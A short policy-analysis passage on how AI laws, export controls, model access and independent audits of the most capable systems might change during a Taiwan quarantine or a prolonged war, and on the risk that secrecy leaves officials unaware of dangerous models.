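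In a quarantine of Taiwan, existing AI laws would probably stay in force, but new ones would be harder to pass. In a long war, officials would probably tighten controls on exports, staff and access to models, while letting public reporting and independent audits lapse for the most capable systems. The controls could make theft by Chinese spies less likely and would let the government stop a dangerous model within hours. But officials might not learn that a model was dangerous, because they would have silenced many of the people most likely to tell them.
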